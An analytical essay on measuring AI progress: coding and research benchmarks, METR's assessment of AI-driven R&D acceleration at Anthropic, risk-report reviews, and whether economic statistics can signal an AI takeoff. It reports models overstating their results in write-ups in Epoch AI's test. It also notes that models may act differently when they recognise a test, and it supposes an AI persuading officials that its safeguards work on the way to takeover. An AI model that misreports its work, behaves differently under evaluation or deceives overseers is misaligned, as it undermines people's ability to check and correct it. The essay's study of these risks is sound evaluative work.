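METR has also measured whether AI helps programmers with their own work. Its best-known trial is now out of date because it used the tools of early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

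METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought both figures understated the benefit. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed the work where AI probably helped most, and this problem makes such trials harder to run as the tools improve.

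SWE-bench, the most widely used coding benchmark, can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. It gives a model a real problem from a public software project and scores the solution with automatic tests. In early 2026 METR asked people who maintain some of those projects to review solutions that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. The main reasons were poor code quality and violations of a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The models were from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally get. The study is therefore better evidence that the automatic tests are lenient than that models can't write code maintainers would accept.

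In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) nevertheless calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability. He points out that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems. That is strong evidence that the tools are useful, but it doesn't show that a given SWE-bench score corresponds to a given amount of useful work. The two views are compatible if programmers fix or discard the bad half and still save time.

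In 2026 engineers also used AI for projects far beyond METR's tasks. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another. The job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in November an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2 write a prototype operating system from scratch,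 working for eight days.

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and rewriting a program is partly like solving many separate problems. So these projects don't necessarily show that a 16-hour horizon is far too low, even though a team-year is thousands of hours. The old program shows exactly what each piece of the new one has to do, so many agents can work in parallel and check their output against it. Clusters of cheap computers were good at breaking codes in the 1990s for much the same reason. A rewrite is weaker evidence of how well agents can do work in which nobody knows yet what the result should be.

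### Success inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of the best data on real work, because it covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. The Remote Labor Index does something similar with freelance projects. The last two rows of this table come from putting OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, and are not OpenAI's own figures.

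| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is much shorter than on METR's tasks, but it doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, though it is less certain because estimating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If it is roughly right, agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Researchers who check every result can still gain a lot from that progress, but companies that want agents to work unsupervised through hundreds of steps need them to be more dependable on short tasks.

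In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and at nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extending METR's chart to newer models gives an 80% horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Part of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster on familiar work. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave METR's horizon about three times longer. Naam's objection is still strong against using the chart to predict when AI will run a research project by itself.

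The average also combines very different success rates across jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

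### Tests of research

Three tests from 2026 tried to measure research ability more directly, and their results look contradictory.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI had to do | Choose experiments and draw conclusions | Invent a better training method | Answer a research question and write a paper |
| Compared with | Best human attempt on each task | A recent method invented by people | The standard for publication |
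| Size | Eight tasks | One method | Two projects |
| Result | 2.3 times as efficient | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Both papers rejected |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from programming. The model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts using less than half as much computing for experiments. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so that month's models must have been only about 30% as efficient as the best human attempts.

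The skill matters because computing power for experiments is scarce. *TastyBench*, a different test of research taste, describes good taste as a multiplier on compute, since a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from each one. A company whose model chose all its experiments this well would learn as much as if it had more than twice as many chips for them. But the model didn't have to choose the research questions in TasteVal, which is often the hardest part of research.

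*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Of the three tests, this one is closest to self-improvement, because better training methods make the next model better.

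The test is also a very hard standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and nobody counts the human teams that looked for an improvement that year and found nothing. An average team with the same budget would probably have scored well below 100% too. Tests like this become outdated quickly. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement came from memory rather than invention.

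Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the memory problem by using questions from two unpublished papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents had six days, thousands of dollars of computing and only the central question of each paper. They did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, stuck with approaches that weren't working, lost track of their instructions and budget, and responded to flaws in the research design with little imagination.

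Two projects are a small sample, and judges who have spent months on their own answer may be hard to please, but the scores were not close to the threshold. Most of these failures are also things TasteVal doesn't test. An agent can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still fail to notice that the whole project isn't working. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Epoch AI tested for invention, so some of the difference may be due to progress between models.

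METR's own research test gives a result in between. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the others achieved little. METR concluded that an AI model was cheaper than a person only up to a budget of between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but thought many weren't very original.

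### Speeding up research at Anthropic

A company can speed up its research without automating all of it. In autumn 2026 four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct attempt so far to measure the feedback loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes its main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

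METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and improved them 1.9 times as fast with it. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, which fits the poor results on whole research projects.

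The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. It is also based on a general capability score, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI is especially good at improving whatever a computer can check, the score will rise faster than the ability to do messier work. The evidence that research is speeding up would then have the same weakness as the coding tests.

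Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic thought the published version was "missing too much" and that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

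### Risk reports that rely on limited ability

These measures already strongly influence decisions about safety. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up research at the company. It had five tasks to help it judge, including a cheaper version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

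METR had reached a similar conclusion in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

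Arguing that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is dangerous if tests understate those abilities. SWE-bench seems to overstate them, which errs on the side of caution, but a set of tasks that only goes up to 16 hours can't measure how far beyond that a model can go. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

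## Economic statistics as a sign of how capable AI is

An AI company can withhold its evidence, and a model may recognise that it is being tested, but neither can do much to distort a country's national accounts. If AI speeds up economic growth well before it becomes dangerous, governments can use the statistics they already collect as a warning. AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether the growth would come first.

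### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

The disagreement is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic output instead. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

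Even in a slow takeoff, where world output doubles in four years, it would grow by about 19% a year. That is much faster than the world economy has ever grown. It now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. If incredibly powerful AI could make output grow by 100% a year, very powerful AI might manage 50%, and he thinks the gap between them is probably years. Many developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise without a sudden jump, and the most powerful systems should arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

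Even steady progress in AI can show up late in output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. In an invented example, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 0.1 and triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
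|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 103 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 107 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 112 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 121 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 140 | 16% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 192 | 37% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 342 | 78% |
| 8 | 656.1 | 783 | 129% |

This barely counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. But AI output grows 27-fold in the first three years while total growth stays below 5%, which a government could easily attribute to a run of good years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the takeoff would be fast. The model also assumes that AI can do every job. If some work still needs people, that work limits total output, and growth speeds up even later.

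### Power before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, but perhaps of different capabilities and after different delays. He thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why. He argues that growth could easily come second, though he doesn't claim to know the order.

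Several of his examples depend on cost or speed. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Companies need time to design products, test them and build factories before they can transform an economy, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

Other examples don't depend on conquest. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret and off the market. An AI system with harmful goals might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards work, and many respected people would probably already be telling them so. Kokotajlo also thinks catastrophe may be easier to cause than growth. He counts dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could speed up world economic growth. Dozens seems too high, but his point would hold even if the number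 were much smaller.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth only picked up noticeably around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years between European dominance and faster growth would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. The precedent is only one case, though. In the comments on a forum version of the essay, Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported part of his argument less well than he had thought.

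One reply to Kokotajlo is that GDP is at least easy to measure. He would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. He suggests asking, for example, whether smaller AI failures come before catastrophic ones, whether many projects share the lead, and how worried people are. These questions are more useful than GDP to a researcher thinking about the future, but it would be hard to base a law on the answers.

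Kokotajlo's critics also reply that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so useful AI should come first. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and that those tasks could well include enough to make a takeover possible. His critics are probably right that AI would earn money before it became that dangerous, but a product can earn billions of dollars a year and still be hard to find in US GDP, which is about $33 trillion.

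Christiano was not persuaded either. He expects, according to Kokotajlo, that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrived.

### Growth and investment in 2026

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. At that rate, output would take about 21 years to double. Much of the AI-related growth came from building data centres and filling them with computers, rather than from AI doing useful work.

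Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models it later runs turn out to be useless. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at a 37.4% annual rate. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP.

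Imports cancel some of AI investment's contribution to GDP. If an American company buys a $40,000 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $40,000 to investment and subtract $40,000 for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

Estimates of the contribution to growth therefore vary. Goldman's hardware figure is roughly half a percentage point a year since 2022, before subtracting imports. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher figure for recent growth from an investment firm's chief economist. He may be counting more kinds of spending, or only the latest and fastest part of the boom. Either way, the figure measures how much companies are spending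 on AI, and so how much they expect from it.

### Productivity, adoption and profit

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of the effects of AI's own work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve study, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect large effects eventually.

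The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* describes a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which asked people who use AI how much longer their work would have taken without it. The researchers estimated a productivity gain of about 5%. If that applied to the whole workforce and had built up over the four years since ChatGPT's release, it would have added about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. American productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity*, so economists would have found such a gain hard to miss.

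Most likely the 5% applies only to people who use AI, or workers overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Some may also save time without producing more. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, likewise found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

The share of businesses that use AI depends heavily on who is counting.

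| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US business establishments that use AI in any function | 25.0% |
| Ramp, a payments company | US businesses in its data that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | Survey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |

The Census figure, which Lichtenberg reports, is the most representative because it includes small firms in every industry. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. None of the three shares measures how much a business uses AI, so a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that has automated half its work.

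AI has hardly raised profits. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption surges, but companies still struggle*. Only 6% worked at "high performers", meaning they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

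### Why capability and profit diverge

AI became much better at paid work over about the same period. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Timing explains part of the gap. McKinsey did its survey in May and early June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2 came out, and Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June. Anthropic also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so even in November, 41.3% was well above what most users could get.

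A higher success rate may also be worth very little until it passes a certain level. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $1,000 for a project. An AI attempt costs almost nothing, but the client has to spend $200 checking it and hires the freelancer anyway if it fails. With a success rate of $s$, the expected cost in dollars is

$$200 + 1000(1-s)$$

At 2.5% this comes to $1,175, so the client is better off not using AI. At 21% it is $990, a saving of $10. At 41.3% it is $787, a saving of more than a fifth. In this example, the agents improve more than eightfold before the client saves even $10, and almost none of that improvement would show up in profits.

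Companies also have to reorganise to benefit. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems, which is often large and harder to observe. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. But a company that already makes money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it, so this doesn't prove that redesign raises profits.

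Some industries may stay slow to change however good AI models get. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* summarises the investor Marc Andreessen's view that government rules hold back new technology in health care, education and housing. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* similarly argues that very strong AI could exist without making everybody rich if governments kept it out of such industries.

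Other benefits have no price, or a misleading one. GDP leaves out most of what people gain from a free chatbot. Statisticians infer the output of many services from revenue. If AI cuts the price of drafting a contract from $1,000 to $100 and the price index doesn't capture the fall, measured output drops by 90%, even though the client gets the same contract. Carollo and colleagues mention the recent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as an example of AI speeding up research. The prize for solving it is $1 million, too little to notice in a $33 trillion economy.

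The strongest models may show up even less in economic statistics, because developers keep some for themselves and offer others only to selected customers. Statisticians mostly value a company's in-house research at cost, so if AI lets a laboratory learn twice as much from the same budget, the measured value of its research stays the same. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That speedup would therefore largely be absent from national accounts until the resulting models reached customers.

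### How late the warning would be

Fast growth would be strong evidence of powerful AI. If American productivity began growing by 10% a year, it would be hard to think of another explanation, and Kokotajlo agrees that nothing else is likely to cause such an acceleration in the next couple of decades. Slow growth is much weaker evidence that AI is harmless. By contrast, a lack of enriched uranium is stronger evidence about nuclear capability than its presence is.

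The reason is that GDP adds up the work of millions of people, while a single use of AI can be dangerous. The models that broke into real companies during hacking tests in 2026 did so without any visible effect on output. An attacker doesn't have to redesign a company's workflow or wait for a quarter of businesses to adopt the same tool. (GDP is a better guide to a state's military potential, because armies also need a great many people and factories.)

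Ordinary variation delays the signal further. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one percentage point, each year is independent, and AI raises average growth by $\delta$ points. An analyst who wants the increase to be twice its standard error needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

years of data. An increase of half a point takes 16 years to detect and an increase of one point takes four. An increase of three points would be clear within a year, but by then AI would already be having a huge effect.

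At the current pace of AI progress, productivity figures come too late to trigger safety testing. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the length of software task that models can complete grows more than 250-fold in three years. If productivity lagged capability by three years, the figures would describe the effects of models that were long out of date. A delay like this would matter less if capability changed slowly and officials knew how long the lag was, but nobody knows its length in advance, so they could not reliably correct for it. Productivity is still a good way to find out how much AI has changed the economy.

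Christiano's definition has the same problem if officials use it as a warning, because they can't apply it until world output has doubled. He meant it to distinguish between two views of how the future might go, and it does that well. His broader expectation has also held up fairly well so far, since weaker AI has become a large business and governments have noticed it before anything like a takeoff in output.

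Soto and colleagues treat data-centre construction as a leading indicator, since companies put up the building before they fill it with computers. Construction figures help forecast how much computing power will be available, but as a measure of what models can do, they have the same weaknesses as any count of computing power.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI depends on the reasons employers choose to give, although it looks like a more direct measure of AI's effects. Lichtenberg reports that American employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a fall of 97% over five months in which the models got better. The count also leaves out companies that hire fewer people instead of cutting jobs.

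Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP, and share prices can move before any product exists. But share prices reflect expected profits, so a dangerous but unprofitable model might not affect them. They can also fall because of competition or higher interest rates while capabilities keep rising.

Revenue from AI is probably the most useful of these figures, because customers pay only for models they find worth the money. In 2023 Christiano guessed that large AI systems were earning about $1 billion a year, and treated the growth of that revenue as evidence for a slow takeoff. Critics answered that AI could also be profitable before a fast takeoff, and they are right that revenue alone can't settle the argument. But revenue has grown early, while AI's effect on national productivity is still hard to detect. Carollo and colleagues find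 that companies developing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.
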